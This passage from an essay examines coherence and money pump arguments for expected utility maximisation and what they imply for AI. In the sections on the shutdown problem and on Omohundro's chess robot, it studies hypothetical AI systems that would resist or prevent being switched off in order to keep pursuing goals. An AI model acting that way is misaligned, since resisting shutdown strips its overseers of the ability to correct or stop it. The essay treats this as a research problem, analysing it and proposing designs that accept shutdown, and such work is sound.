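- It knows every offer in advance and reasons backwards from the last one.
- Its preferences stay the same throughout.
- It ignores the options it has already turned down.
- It describes an outcome in the same way whatever the alternatives were.

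We can turn an argument like this into a theorem by making its assumptions into axioms, as a commenter on Thornley's post did in a few lines. His agent has a price for moving between any two situations, which is negative if someone would have to pay the agent to move. Suppose the agent never loses money on a round trip. If it would pay to move from x to y, and from y to z, then it must demand money to move from z back to x, because otherwise it would lose money on the whole trip. The commenter noted that this assumes completeness, since the agent has a price for every pair, and that the prices never change.

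Money pump arguments therefore replace one set of assumptions with another. This can still be progress, since many people are more certain that they don't want to pay for nothing than that their preferences must be transitive. But a critic who doubted transitivity can instead doubt that an agent should ignore the past, and the money pump gives no reason to think it should.

### Independence and continuity

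Yudkowsky's pump for independence uses a variant of the Allais choices. An agent prefers $1 million for certain (A) to a 90% chance of $5 million (B), but it prefers a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. A coin toss will decide whether the agent gets to play, and a switch, initially set to A, determines which option it gets if it does. Before the toss, A gives the agent a 50% chance of $1 million and B gives it a 45% chance of $5 million, so it pays a penny to switch to B. If the toss lets it play, it faces the original choice and pays another penny to switch back to A.

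Foresight stops this pump too, because an agent that expects to move the switch back will not pay to move it in the first place. Gustafsson claims to have compelling pumps for completeness, transitivity and independence that work even on agents with foresight. However, Thornley points out that, according to a footnote in Gustafsson's book, the arguments for the other axioms assume completeness, so they fail if the argument for completeness fails.

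Gustafsson accepts that there is no money pump for continuity. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, the philosopher Adam Bales (2023) discusses the closest substitute for one. An agent that puts avoiding death before everything else will pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of death, and also to avoid a one-in-a-trillion risk. The agent gets a lower risk for its money, so this is not a sure loss, though it may look foolish. Bales adds that an AI designed to promote wellbeing might have preferences like this if it gave infinite weight to the suffering of infinitely many people.

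Bales suggests that a defender could keep continuity as a simplifying assumption, like those scientists make in other models, or use a weaker theorem that doesn't require it. Either would be reasonable, but neither supports the claim that an agent without a utility function must be open to a sure loss.

### Omohundro's derivation

Step 1 appears to have come from Omohundro's *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (2007). He tried to derive von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem from the absence of vulnerabilities, without assuming their axioms. Thornley finds two errors in the derivation.

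The first is that Omohundro overlooked completeness. He argued that an agent must not have circular preferences, and treated this as if it put all the options in a single order, an error that by itself invalidates the derivation. The traveller who cannot weigh food against museums has no circular preferences, but has no such order either. Ruling out circular preferences does not even establish transitivity. An agent that prefers x to y and y to z, but has no preference between x and z, violates transitivity without having circular preferences.

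The second is that he overlooked continuity. For choices under risk, he offered what he called a simpler variant of a 1987 argument by the economist Jerry Green. But Green assumed every axiom except independence, including continuity, and claimed only "a qualified bolstering" of the case for independence.

### Preferential gaps and the pump for completeness

Thornley argues that an agent offered x or y may have a preferential gap between them and choose arbitrarily. This answers a line of thought that can make completeness seem too obvious to need an argument, which is that the agent has to take one option and so must either prefer one or be indifferent.

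His example is a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If the agent has no preference between them, and still has none after we add a dollar to the egg, it has a gap and is not indifferent.

This test has assumptions too. In *Small amendment arguments*, van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025) work out the exact conditions under which such tests reveal incompleteness. Indifference, for example, has to carry over from one comparison to the next. Someone might notice an extra half-lump of sugar when comparing two cups of coffee, but not when comparing coffee with tea. They would then fail the test even if their preferences were complete. Van Hees and colleagues also conclude that the incompleteness these tests do reveal need not prevent rational choice.

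The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a money pump for completeness in 1997, and Gustafsson discusses it in his book. It has two steps:

1. The agent holds the egg and gets an offer to swap it for the album. It has no preference between them, so it may accept.
2. The agent then gets an offer to swap the album for the egg less a dollar. It has no preference between these either, so it may accept again.

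An agent that accepts both offers has lost a dollar. But it could have refused either one without going against its preferences, whereas the diner with circular preferences preferred every swap.

Thornley therefore proposes that such agents never choose an option that is worse, by their own preferences, than one they have already turned down. An agent that has given up the egg will then refuse the egg less a dollar and keep the album. He argues that this policy protects the agent against every money pump for completeness and never makes it act against a preference. His proof assumes that the agent has transitive strict preferences, knows the offers in advance, and can use backward induction.

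Suppose the agent can take A now, or move on and then choose between B and C.

1. The agent moves on only if at least one of B and C is not worse than A. Otherwise it would foresee that it was bound to end up with something worse than A, and would take A.
2. Suppose B is worse than A. The policy then forbids B, so the agent must take C.
3. Suppose that taking C went against a preference, which means that C is worse than B.
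4. C is worse than B and B is worse than A, so by transitivity C is worse than A.
5. Both B and C are then worse than A, which contradicts line 1. So C is not worse than B, and the agent can take it without acting against a preference.

The proof also works with more options. If an allowed option were worse than a forbidden one, it would also be worse than whatever the agent had turned down, so the policy would have forbidden it too.

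The same policy works less well for the diner. After refusing to pay a penny and then refusing the onion, the diner cannot take the pineapple, having ranked it below onion. That leaves the mushroom, even though the diner prefers pineapple. Both agents can avoid a sure loss by remembering what they turned down, but only the diner has to act against a preference to do so. The case against circular preferences is therefore stronger than the case against incomplete ones.

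Gustafsson has another money pump, meant to *force* an agent with a gap in its preferences into a loss. According to a commenter on Thornley's post, it relies on a principle of precaution, which says roughly that an agent should avoid a situation in which it might later make itself worse off and could not make itself better off. The commenter saw no need for this caution in an agent that can choose well once in that situation.

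### Whether such an agent ends up acting as if its preferences were complete

Another commenter thought that Thornley's policy concedes the point, because an agent that sticks to its earlier choices looks from the outside just like one that ranked the options all along.

Whether it does depends on how long the agent remembers what it has turned down. Suppose that in January it takes the album instead of the egg plus a dollar, and in June it takes the egg less a dollar instead of the album. No utility function fits both choices, since the album would have to be worth at least as much as the egg plus a dollar and no more than the egg less a dollar. If the agent treats January and June as separate problems, it can make both choices without breaking the policy. If it never forgets, the policy forbids the second choice. Each refusal then rules out some later choices, and the agent's behaviour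 can increasingly resemble that of an agent with a complete ranking.

Wentworth and Lorell give a different reason to expect this in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023). They picture an agent with incomplete preferences as a committee whose members each have their own utility function and can veto any change. They argue that the members would all gain by agreeing in advance to accept some changes that one of them would otherwise veto.

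For example, a coin toss might decide which of two offers the traveller with two scores receives. One offer improves the food by 0.3 and makes the museums worse by 0.1, and the other improves the museums by 0.3 and makes the food worse by 0.1. Neither offer improves both scores, so a traveller who waits for the toss may refuse whichever one arrives. A traveller who decides before the toss has four plans to choose from.

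| Plan | Average change in food | Average change in museums | Weight on food for which the plan is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse both offers | 0 | 0 | none |
| Accept only the food offer | +0.15 | −0.05 | 75% or more |
| Accept only the museum offer | −0.05 | +0.15 | 25% or less |
| Accept either offer | +0.10 | +0.10 | 25% to 75% |

Accepting either offer is better on both counts than refusing both. The traveller has no such reason to reject the other two plans. But each of the three remaining plans is what someone with a fixed weight on food would choose. So once the traveller avoids the dominated plan, an observer can describe the choice as maximising a single utility function.

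This argument is sound for the case it describes, but the traveller has to know the odds and foresee both kinds of offer. If the museum offer comes as a surprise years after the food offer, the traveller could never see that refusing both was a mistake. The traveller can also act on one weight in this series of offers and a different weight in the next. If there are few plans and no way to randomise between them, an undominated plan may not be best for any weight. The farmer's barley is an example if the farmer cannot toss a coin between wheat and sorghum.

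Sami Petersen treated the question formally in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023). He defined a rule by which the agent compares whole plans and rejects any that another plan beats, and he proved that an agent following this rule does not pursue dominated strategies. He also argued that the agent's earlier choices need not gradually force it to behave as if its preferences were complete, an effect known in this debate as "trammelling". Bales, by contrast, suspects that the pump for completeness succeeds if the aim is only to predict an AI's behaviour and not to describe how it decides, though he does not argue this in detail.

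Thornley and Petersen have therefore shown that an agent can have incomplete preferences and still avoid dominated strategies, which refutes step 1 as stated. They have not shown that such an agent would keep behaving differently from an expected utility maximiser in every environment, which depends on how many of its choices it plans as a single problem.

### What rationality requires and what AI will do

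Gustafsson argues that rationality requires the axioms, whereas step 3 is a forecast that advanced AI will satisfy them. These claims need different evidence.

A money pump only has to be possible to support a requirement of rationality. Gustafsson is criticizing the structure of the agent's preferences, and a structure that would lead to a sure loss in some situation is defective even if that situation never arises. The evidence for such a requirement is mostly argument about what an agent has reason to do, such as whether it should ignore the past.

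A money pump helps forecast an AI's behaviour only if something would make the AI avoid it. Anyone basing a forecast on one needs evidence that training or competition would penalise the loss, that the benefits of removing the vulnerability would outweigh the drawbacks, and that the AI would remove it by satisfying the axiom rather than in some easier way, such as following Thornley's policy. Bales gives several reasons to doubt that even highly capable systems would become completely immune to such losses.

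Company boards can have circular preferences, even though firms compete fiercely. Many boards decide by majority vote. If Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X, their board prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Boards keep voting, presumably because nobody is in a position to take their money through a cycle of trades, or because voting has advantages that outweigh that risk. The comparison with AI is only suggestive, since a board is not a single mind and an AI's developers may find its preferences easier to change.

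Bales also points out that people rarely lose money to money pumps. They lose it to fraud, threats, and investors who understand the market better, and satisfying the axioms doesn't protect against these. A developer might protect an AI's money better by teaching it finance than by making its preferences transitive.

An AI with circular preferences might even have a reason not to remove them from a successor it builds. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A successor with transitive preferences must lack at least one of these preferences, and might prefer A to C. It would then pay to swap C for A, which the first AI considers a change for the worse. Omohundro expected self-improving systems to repair such vulnerabilities as a matter of course, but this example shows that the repair can have a drawback for the system making it.

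Bales does accept a weaker forecast, that pressure to be capable will probably push AI systems towards avoiding sure losses, mainly in situations that they are likely to meet and that involve serious losses. An argument about AI fails the fourth check if it shows that an agent with certain preferences *could* lose money and then concludes that no advanced system will have those preferences.

### Incomplete preferences and AI that accepts shutdown

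Completeness also matters because some researchers want to build AI that violates it. The shutdown problem is to design an AI that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise does its job well. Thornley has proved results suggesting that this is hard for an agent with ordinary preferences. An agent that prefers the button pressed or prefers it unpressed will try to bring about the outcome it prefers, and an agent that makes enough distinctions to be useful will usually have one of these preferences.

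His proposed solution is to give the agent preferences only between histories in which it runs for the same length of time. For example, a robot that makes coffee may have to shut down at noon or in the evening. It prefers five cups by noon to four cups by noon, and nine by evening to eight by evening. But it has a preferential gap between any history in which it shuts down at noon and any in which it shuts down in the evening.

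A robot that was indifferent between four cups by noon and eight by evening would prefer nine by evening to four by noon, so it would have a reason to keep running. With a gap instead of indifference, no number of extra cups would make the robot prefer the longer history. To cover uncertainty, Thornley adds the condition that the robot prefers one option to another if the first does better for some shutdown time and no worse for any. If interfering with the button takes as long as making one cup, a robot that interferes makes one fewer cup by any given shutdown time, so it prefers to leave the button alone.

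The dispute about acting as if one's preferences were complete has practical consequences here. If Wentworth and Lorell's argument applied to this robot, the robot might come to act as if it ranked shutdown times against each other, which would again give it a reason to interfere with the button.

In the model in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025), the incomplete preferences belong to a human, and a robot tries to satisfy them. The robot learns what the human wants from the human's choices between pairs of options, then either acts, does nothing, or defers to the human. Developers collect such data to train language models, usually by making people pick the better of two answers. But a person who can't compare the two answers may pick one today and the other tomorrow, which looks like error to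 the robot. Benavoli and colleagues prove that a robot will never defer if it sees the human as prone to error and has no uncertainty about what the human wants. If the human is rational and may answer "I can't compare these", deferring is never worse than the robot's other options.

For shutdown, Benavoli and colleagues give up continuity instead, which allows some differences in value to be infinitely larger than others (a "non-Archimedean" utility). They first consider a robot that gets a fixed bonus for obeying the shutdown instruction. Suppose the bonus is 10 and each task is worth 6. The robot obeys if disobeying would let it finish one more task, but not if it could finish three, which are worth 18. An infinite bonus would not help, because every obedient option would score infinity and the robot could not rank them. Their solution is a lexicographic preference, which ranks options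 by obedience to the instruction first and by the tasks second.

The word "requires" in their title is too strong because, by their own proof, a finite bonus is enough whenever the total value of the tasks has a known limit. They leave open how to build such preferences into a working system. They acknowledge that a strict priority can be disastrous when consequences are uncertain. A robot that put "do not kill" above everything could not drive to fetch a coffee, because every car journey carries some risk of a fatal accident. They think the shutdown instruction is an easier case because it is clear and people can prepare for its consequences, as airlines do by keeping a qualified pilot on board in case the autopilot shuts off.

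## Checking that the claim rules something out

Step 3 of the argument is the forecast that sufficiently advanced AI will be representable as maximising expected utility. Some critics call this forecast tautological too, here meaning that it is compatible with any behaviour. This complaint is different from the one about logical truth, and more serious if it is correct, because a forecast that fits everything an AI might do gives us no reason to expect one thing over another. The fifth check is to name a behaviour that would contradict the claim.

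### A utility function for any behaviour

Suppose a robot presses a left or right button three times, and it happens to press left, right, right. That is one of eight possible sequences. We give it a utility of 1 and the other seven 0, so by this measure the robot did the best it could. If it had pressed right, left, left, we would have given the 1 to that sequence instead.

The trick also works when chance plays a part. A history is everything that happens from start to finish. We give a utility of 1 to every history in which the robot always does what its program makes it do in that situation, and 0 to the rest. Following the program then has an expected utility of 1, the highest possible, whatever the probabilities are. A function that gives every history the same utility also works, because every choice then has the same expected utility.

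None of this conflicts with von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. An agent that ranks lotteries over histories by either of these functions satisfies all four axioms, because the axioms restrict how preferences relate to each other but not what the outcomes can be.

The claim gains content when we restrict the utility function. Suppose the robot assigns one fixed value to every left press and a different fixed value to every right press. Its total utility is then highest if it presses the same button all three times. The claim that it maximises utility now rules out six of the eight sequences, including the one it produced. Wentworth and Lorell's toy theorem also restricts the utility function, by assuming that only the final state has any value.

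### Splitting outcomes to remove a cycle

A milder version of the trick can remove a cycle by counting one outcome as two. The pizza diner prefers onion to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. If we treat mushroom when the alternative was onion as a different outcome from mushroom when the alternative was pineapple, these preferences no longer form a cycle.

| Outcome | Utility |
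|---|---|
| mushroom, when the alternative was onion | 3 |
| onion | 2 |
| pineapple | 1 |
| mushroom, when the alternative was pineapple | 0 |

In each of the three comparisons, the diner now prefers the option with the higher utility. The economist Hodgson (2012), in *On the Limits of Rational Choice Theory*, points out that a defender of utility maximisation can always make preferences fit in this way. Any two servings of mushroom differ at least slightly in timing or surroundings. The psychologist Amos Tversky made the general point in 1975.

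Some such redescriptions are plainly right, so we can't forbid them all. *Consistent Choice and Falsifiability of the Maximization Hypothesis* (Dasgupta, Kumar and Pattanaik, 1999) adapts an example from the economist Amartya Sen. A party guest takes an apple when the fruit tray holds several apples, oranges and pears, but takes an orange when it holds several oranges and only one apple. The guest looks inconsistent if the options are described as "apple" and "orange". But taking the last apple is rude, so the guest has a good reason to treat it as a different option from taking one of several.

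An observer can also mistake an agent's actions for its outcomes. Dasgupta and colleagues describe a two-player game in which the first player chooses *a* when *a*, *b* and *c* are available, but chooses *c* when *b* is removed. This looks as inconsistent as ordering fish and then switching to steak on hearing that the chicken has run out. But the player is pursuing points in both cases, and removing *b* changes what the opponent will do. With *b* available, *a* earns the first player 2 points. Without *b*, the opponent makes a different move, so *a* earns nothing and *c* earns 1.

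The philosopher John Broome defended a rule for telling good redescriptions from bad ones, much like the one Gustafsson uses in his money pumps. It lets the guest distinguish the last apple from the others, and it stops the diner from splitting the mushroom option into two without a reason. It has the same drawback as Gustafsson's rule, which is that someone has to judge which differences could justify a preference.

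Having no such rule also causes a problem. Completeness requires the diner to compare "mushroom, when the alternative was onion" with "mushroom, when the alternative was pineapple". Nobody can offer the diner that choice, because both descriptions would be false if the two were offered together. Finer descriptions therefore keep evidence from counting against the axioms partly by adding preferences that no choice could reveal.

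### The economists' version of the dispute

Economists have argued since the 1930s about whether theories of this kind have any content. In a 1938 book, Terence Hutchison, who had heard Carnap lecture and read Karl Popper on scientific method, divided the propositions of economics into those that evidence could refute and those it could not. O'Brien's *Terence Wilmot Hutchison* (2009) explains that Hutchison put pure theory in the second group because its definitions already implied its conclusions. He also put most economic "laws" there, because each held only if other things were equal, and economists let that condition cover so much that no evidence could count against the law. Hutchison wanted economists to state clearly what would prove a theory wrong.

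In 1981, Lawrence Boland argued that logic alone makes it impossible to refute the hypothesis that people maximise. Mongin (1986) quotes Boland's version in *Are "All-and-Some" Statements Falsifiable After All?*: "For all decision makers there is something they maximize". We can never verify a statement about all decision-makers, because there may always be another one to check. Boland thought we could never refute the claim that a given person maximises something, because there are infinitely many candidates and we cannot eliminate them one by one.

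The second half of this argument is wrong. Dasgupta and colleagues offer a deliberately silly claim of the same form, that everyone brought up outside a clinic breathed some air pollutant in their first year that makes people completely bald by 25. One such person with hair at thirty refutes the claim, so nobody needs to test the pollutants one at a time. Mongin shows that the same is true of utility, because a single cycle like the diner's rules out every candidate utility function at once.

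Mongin also discusses an example from the economist Herbert Simon that helps show where Boland went wrong. Suppose we measure two quantities twice and get x = 1 and y = 2, then x = 2 and y = 5. The claim that y = kx with the same k in every measurement is false, because k would have to be both 2 and 2.5. The claim that each measurement has some k such that y = kx is true of these results, and of any others in which x is not zero. Similarly, the claim that one utility function fits all of an agent's choices can be false, but some utility function will always fit any single choice. Someone who explains each new action of an AI with a new utility function is claiming only that each action fits some function.

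Boland later explained that he had been writing about how economists use the maximisation hypothesis. Whenever evidence refutes one utility function, they can assert that the person maximises another. But if the evidence is a cycle of preferences, no utility function over the same options will fit it, so a defender of the hypothesis has to redefine the options.

Bruce Caldwell agreed with Boland's conclusion in 1983 but gave different reasons. He thought the hypothesis was empty because it does not specify what people maximise, and compared it to the claim that people maximise "glitch", when nobody knows what glitch is. He added that a defender can blame any inconsistent choice on a change in the person's preferences or information. Dasgupta and colleagues reply that we could catch someone failing to maximise glitch without knowing what it is. If glitch puts the options in a fixed order,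 a person who maximises it and picks *x* and rejects *y* cannot later pick *y* and reject *x*. Their version of the hypothesis also requires a single ordering throughout, so a change of preferences would violate it.

Even so, they conclude that nobody can refute the hypothesis on its own, because an observer can never be sure of having listed the options as the agent sees them. An apparent violation shows only that either the list is wrong or the agent is inconsistent. They acknowledge that all scientific tests share this weakness because they depend on background assumptions. Observers would avoid it only if they controlled every feature of the situation that might matter to the agent, and knew that they did. Observers can come closer to this with software by restarting a program from the same saved state.

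Hodgson distinguishes maximising utility from maximising payoffs such as money, a distinction both sides often missed. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other player rejects the split, both get nothing. A player who cares only about money should accept any offer above zero. People often don't play this way in experiments, apparently because they also care about fairness, honour or custom. Hodgson concludes that the evidence has refuted payoff maximisation but not utility maximisation, because defenders of the latter can add a utility for fairness. He denies that this makes utility maximisation a tautology, since people might not in fact be maximising anything, but he thinks no evidence could ever show that they aren't.

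Mongin and Hodgson are discussing different claims, though they seem to disagree. Mongin assumes the options are bundles of goods that an observer can identify in advance, so a cycle refutes the hypothesis. Hodgson lets the defender add circumstances afterwards, and he is right that a determined defender could do this forever. But a defender who explains every cycle by some unspecified difference between Tuesday's mushroom and Wednesday's can no longer predict what the diner will order on Thursday.

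### Two purchases that no utility function fits

Two purchases can be enough to show that an agent isn't maximising utility, if we fix the options and assume that it always wants more of the goods. Suppose it buys apples and pears on two days. On Monday an apple costs $2 and a pear $1, and on Tuesday the prices are reversed.

| Day | Cost of 4 apples and 1 pear | Cost of 1 apple and 4 pears | What the agent buys |
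|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | $9 | $6 | 4 apples and 1 pear |
| Tuesday | $6 | $9 | 1 apple and 4 pears |

On Monday, the agent could have bought Tuesday's bundle and an extra apple for $8. It spent $9 on Monday's bundle instead, so it must like Monday's bundle at least as much as Tuesday's bundle with an extra apple. It must therefore like Monday's bundle more than Tuesday's bundle alone. On Tuesday, it could have bought Monday's bundle and an extra pear for $8. By the same reasoning, it must like Tuesday's bundle more than Monday's. No utility function that increases with the amount of fruit can satisfy both conditions.

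These purchases violate the Generalised Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP). Economists say that a purchase reveals a preference for the chosen bundle over any other the agent could have afforded. GARP requires that if purchases reveal a preference for one bundle over another, directly or through a chain of other bundles, the agent never buys the second when the first is strictly cheaper. Sydney Afriat's 1967 theorem, as Andrews states it, is that a finite list of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if some continuous, concave utility function that increases with the quantity of goods fits all of them. (Concave means, roughly, that extra units add less and less utility.) We can check GARP, unlike Savage's axioms, using only the purchases we have observed.

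Andrews also describes a score for purchases that violate GARP, the critical cost efficiency index. To calculate it, we count a bundle as rejected only if it cost no more than a certain fraction of what the agent spent, and find the highest fraction below which no contradiction appears. In the fruit example, the rejected bundle cost $6 each time and the agent spent $9, so the score is 6/9, or about 0.67. Purchases that satisfy GARP score 1. Yudkowsky expected advanced machines to be consistent "at least approximately", which is vague, but purchases could refute his forecast if he named a minimum score and a range of goods.

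The result depends on the restrictions. Without the assumption that more is better, the agent might be indifferent between all bundles, so any purchase would be as good as any other. The agent might also care about prices. On both days it bought more of whichever fruit was more expensive, perhaps to show off. If it treats a $2 apple as a different good from a $1 apple, the contradiction disappears.

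The test must also be one that an agent could fail. If prices had been the same on both days and only the budget had changed, no pair of purchases could have violated GARP, so a perfect score would have meant nothing. Even a perfect score on a demanding test doesn't establish what the agent wants, because many utility functions fit the same purchases.

Some axioms are easier to test than others. The economists Chambers, Echenique and Shmaya argue in *The Axiomatic Structure of Empirical Content* that a theory's predictive power is limited to its falsifiable claims. Their example is transitivity, because choices between pairs of options can reveal a violation. Mongin notes that no finite number of observations can refute an axiom of continuity. An agent that puts avoiding death before everything else violates continuity, but any finite list of its choices fits an ordinary utility function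 in which death is bad enough. So assuming continuity makes no difference if we only want to predict a finite number of choices.

### The dispute about AI

Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher, raised the problem for AI in 2018. He argued that coherence alone does not entail goal-directed behaviour, by which he meant roughly what looks to us like pursuing a goal, such as gathering resources and acting in similar ways across different situations. Grace (2021) sets out his reasoning in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* before replying to it. A robot that only twitches on the ground maximises the utility function that gives 1 to each twitch it makes and 0 to anything else. So we cannot conclude that an AI will pursue goals in this sense just because it maximises expected utility. Nor can we conclude that it will be dangerous, since many kinds of behaviour are harmless.

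Money pumps face the same difficulty. Someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home has spent a lot of money to end up where they started. Grace imagines the airline boasting that it has money-pumped this customer. The customer isn't worried, because they wanted to see Paris and then come home. An agent that cares about whole histories can likewise regard any series of trades as one it wanted to make.

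Grace accepts that coherence excludes no behaviour, but she thinks Shah's conclusion doesn't follow. Coherence can make some behaviour more likely without making any behaviour impossible. A die weighted towards six can still land on one, but knowing the weighting helps us predict the next throw. Refuting a claim of this kind takes data on how often many systems behave in a given way, because one odd action is compatible with it.

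She also argues that an agent's coherence depends on the preferences it actually has, not only on whether an observer can find a utility function that fits its behaviour. In her example, an AI assistant offers to buy its user a gym membership for $5 a week, then agrees to pay $7 for one that adds morning classes, and finally accepts $1 off for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week for less than the original $5 would have bought. An observer could suppose that the assistant wanted exactly this series of deals, or that it enjoys agreeing to things. But if the assistant actually has internal preferences for a better membership and for saving money, and weighs them differently from one comparison to the next, then it has a reason to change, and once it changes it will act differently.

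Grace compares two couples in parked cars to show that people can have preferences that don't show in their behavior. One couple is happy to sit there. In the other car, one person wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. Both cars are stationary, but only the second couple is likely to settle an argument and drive off.

She then guesses where such changes would lead. An agent that is indifferent to buying a red ball at any price from ten to fifteen blue balls will probably settle on a price of about twelve. It is much less likely to develop a passion for one particular sequence of red and blue balls. The reformed agent would therefore want roughly what it wanted before and waste less in getting it, which makes it more goal-directed in Shah's sense. But an agent that consistently values red balls at fifteen blue ones on Tuesdays and ten on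 other days is already coherent, so nothing inside it pushes it to change. (Its owner might, if the owner values red balls the same every day.)

Grace calls these hypotheses "initially plausible" and does not claim to know how strong the pressure is. People still make the Allais choices after hundreds of thousands of years of evolution. Her argument also assumes that an incoherent agent would want to become coherent. She says this is not clear, and Bales's AI, which prefers to keep its circular preferences, is a reason to doubt it.

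Shah replied that Grace had misread his target. He accepted that coherence arguments might explain how an agent that weakly has goals comes to pursue them more systematically. He rejected the inference from "this system is highly intelligent" to "it cares about something". He thought a very capable expert system, a program that answers questions from a large store of specialist knowledge, might not care about anything, and he was unsure whether the language model GPT-3 did. Grace agreed that the pressure she described probably does not act on a system with no goals at all. They ended up close to agreement, and coherence theorems gave no support to the step from intelligence to having any goals.

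The AI researcher Richard Ngo thought Grace's reply skipped a more basic problem. If we define expected utility maximisation by behaviour alone, every agent counts as a maximiser. Grace appeals to preferences inside the agent instead. But in a footnote she suggests identifying them by whether they tend to produce actions that favour certain outcomes in a range of circumstances, which again relies on behaviour. Ngo sympathised, since he didn't know how to define preferences without mentioning behaviour either. But he concluded that nobody has explained what it means for a real agent to be a coherent expected utility maximiser, so arguments about how likely AI is to become one are premature.

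Ngo compared utility to the health points of a character in a computer game, who dies when they reach zero. We could prove theorems about health points in games, and real people also die if they suffer enough damage, but it doesn't follow that people have health points. Another commenter objected that a theorem showing that the best way to prioritise patients uses such a number would be a great advance. Ngo agreed that it might help doctors to prioritise, but doubted that it would help anyone design an artificial liver. He thought that using utilities to reason about AI design was a similar mistake.

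Wentworth had objected to Shah's argument on different grounds. He called the claim that all behaviour can be viewed as maximisation "wildly misleading", because it is true only if we choose a trivial notion of outcomes, such as entire histories of the universe. A coherence theorem starts with some notion of outcomes and resources, and the result is only as informative as that notion. He expected such theorems to have real implications for a bacterium searching for food with limited energy. Suppose the outcomes are food gained and energy spent. A bacterium that regularly spent three units of energy to get a unit of food in one place, but would not spend one unit to get the same food in another, would not be maximising any fixed combination of the two. Wentworth welcomed the possibility that a prediction ruling out such behaviour might be false, because we would then learn something about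 bacteria or natural selection.

He added that Shah's construction works less well if we know what a system would do in other situations, as we often do. Shah accepted this. But Grace's version of the twitching robot's utility function covers those situations too, since it assigns a utility of 1 to whatever the robot would do in each of them. This extra knowledge therefore helps only if we have also limited what counts as an outcome. Once we have decided that only food and energy matter, the bacterium's behavior in each further situation could prove us wrong.

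Shah agreed that coherence theorems have content when applied to a particular system with plausible assumptions about its resources. He had been arguing against people who inferred danger from intelligence and coherence alone. Wentworth's answer doesn't support that inference, but it does show that critics are wrong to dismiss every use of the theorems because "everything maximises something". Limiting the outcomes also partly answers Ngo's objection, because we can then test whether a system acts as a maximiser of those outcomes, though not whether anything inside it corresponds to a utility.

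### Carrying out the check

To apply the check to a forecast about AI, take these steps before looking at how any system behaves.

1. List what counts as an outcome, and which differences between situations do not matter.
2. State any restrictions on the utility function, such as that more money is always better, or that it stays the same from one day to the next.
3. Describe something the system could do that no permitted utility function would fit. If the forecast is about probabilities, give a frequency that would count against it.
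4. Check that the rest of the argument uses the same outcomes and restrictions.

If we take Omohundro's description of his chess robot literally, the only outcome that matters is the number of games it plays, and the claim that it maximises the expected number does rule something out. The claim would be false if the robot knew that someone was about to switch it off, knew that it could prevent this without giving up any games and then play a thousand more, and did nothing.

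A defender might answer that the robot must have wanted to be switched off at that moment. This preserves the claim that the robot maximises some utility function, but only by counting whole histories as the outcomes instead of games of chess. The defender can no longer infer that the robot will seek resources or resist being switched off, because those predictions depended on it wanting to play as much chess as possible. An argument fails the fourth step if it treats whole histories as the outcomes to establish that every advanced AI will maximise expected utility, then switches to games, money or resources to predict what the AI will do.

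## Listing what the ideal agent leaves out

A forecast that rules out a lot of behaviour can still describe an agent that nobody could build. The agents in the choice theorems never make a mistake in arithmetic, run out of time or change their minds. Theorists know these assumptions, called idealisations, are false of real agents, but make them to keep the mathematics manageable. The sixth check is to list a theorem's idealisations and find out which ones the forecast depends on.

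### When a simplification is harmless

Physics textbooks often ignore friction. On a 30-degree slope without friction, a block accelerates at 4.9 metres per second squared. If the coefficient of friction is 0.01, the true figure is about 4.8, so the textbook answer is off by less than 2%. Halving the friction also halves the error.

But any friction at all will eventually stop a puck sliding across an endless level table. If we ignore friction, we will wrongly conclude that the puck never stops, however slippery the table is. Ignoring friction is harmless only for conclusions where the error shrinks to nothing as the assumption gets closer to the truth.

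Levine describes a theorem by the AI researchers Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt about inferring what an agent believes from how it acts. Suppose a disease has two forms. Treatment A cures 90% of patients with the first form, treatment B cures 60% of patients with the second, and neither works on the other form. A perfect doctor who can't tell the forms apart switches from B to A when the chance of the first form reaches 40%, because the two treatments are then equally likely to work (0.4 × 0.9 = 0.6 × 0.6). An observer who sees the doctor switch at 40% can infer that the doctor thinks A is 1.5 times as effective against its form as B is against the other.

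Suppose the doctor is imperfect, and may accept a chance of a cure up to 1.5 percentage points below the best available. The switch can then come anywhere between 39% and 41%, and the observer's estimate will be between 1.44 and 1.56. Richens and Everitt proved that small shortfalls in an agent's choices generally lead to small errors in what we infer about its beliefs. Their theorem has other idealisations, such as an observer who knows exactly what the agent wants, but it doesn't need a perfect agent. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, as usually stated, doesn't cover agents that only nearly satisfy the axioms.

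### Five idealisations in the choice theorems

Logical omniscience means knowing everything that follows logically from what one already knows, including all the theorems of any mathematics one accepts. Few of us know whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. The laws of probability forbid a credence of 10% that it is, even though that seems sensible. They require that if A guarantees B, an agent is at least as sure of B as of A. If the digit is a 7, that is a mathematical truth, so every sentence guarantees it, including "1 + 1 = 2", and the agent must be as sure of it as of that sum. If the digit is not a 7, the agent's credence must be zero.

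A bookmaker who has computed the digit can therefore make a Dutch book against anyone who says 10%. If the digit is a 7, he buys a ticket from them for 10 cents and collects $1. If it isn't, he sells them the worthless ticket for 10 cents. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) credits the philosopher Ellery Eells with observing that a bookmaker needs to know only one logical fact that the agent doesn't. Savage's theorem also rules out the 10% answer, because pi has the same digit in that place in every possible state of the world.

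A second idealisation is that thinking takes no time or resources. Ian Hacking's *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (1967) discusses Savage's own remark that someone betting on a remote digit of pi would have to compute it to comply fully with the theory, even if the computation cost more than the prize. An agent planning twenty steps ahead, with ten possible actions at each step, has 10²⁰ sequences to compare, which would take more than 3,000 years at a billion per second. A real agent has to spend some of its thinking on deciding when to stop.

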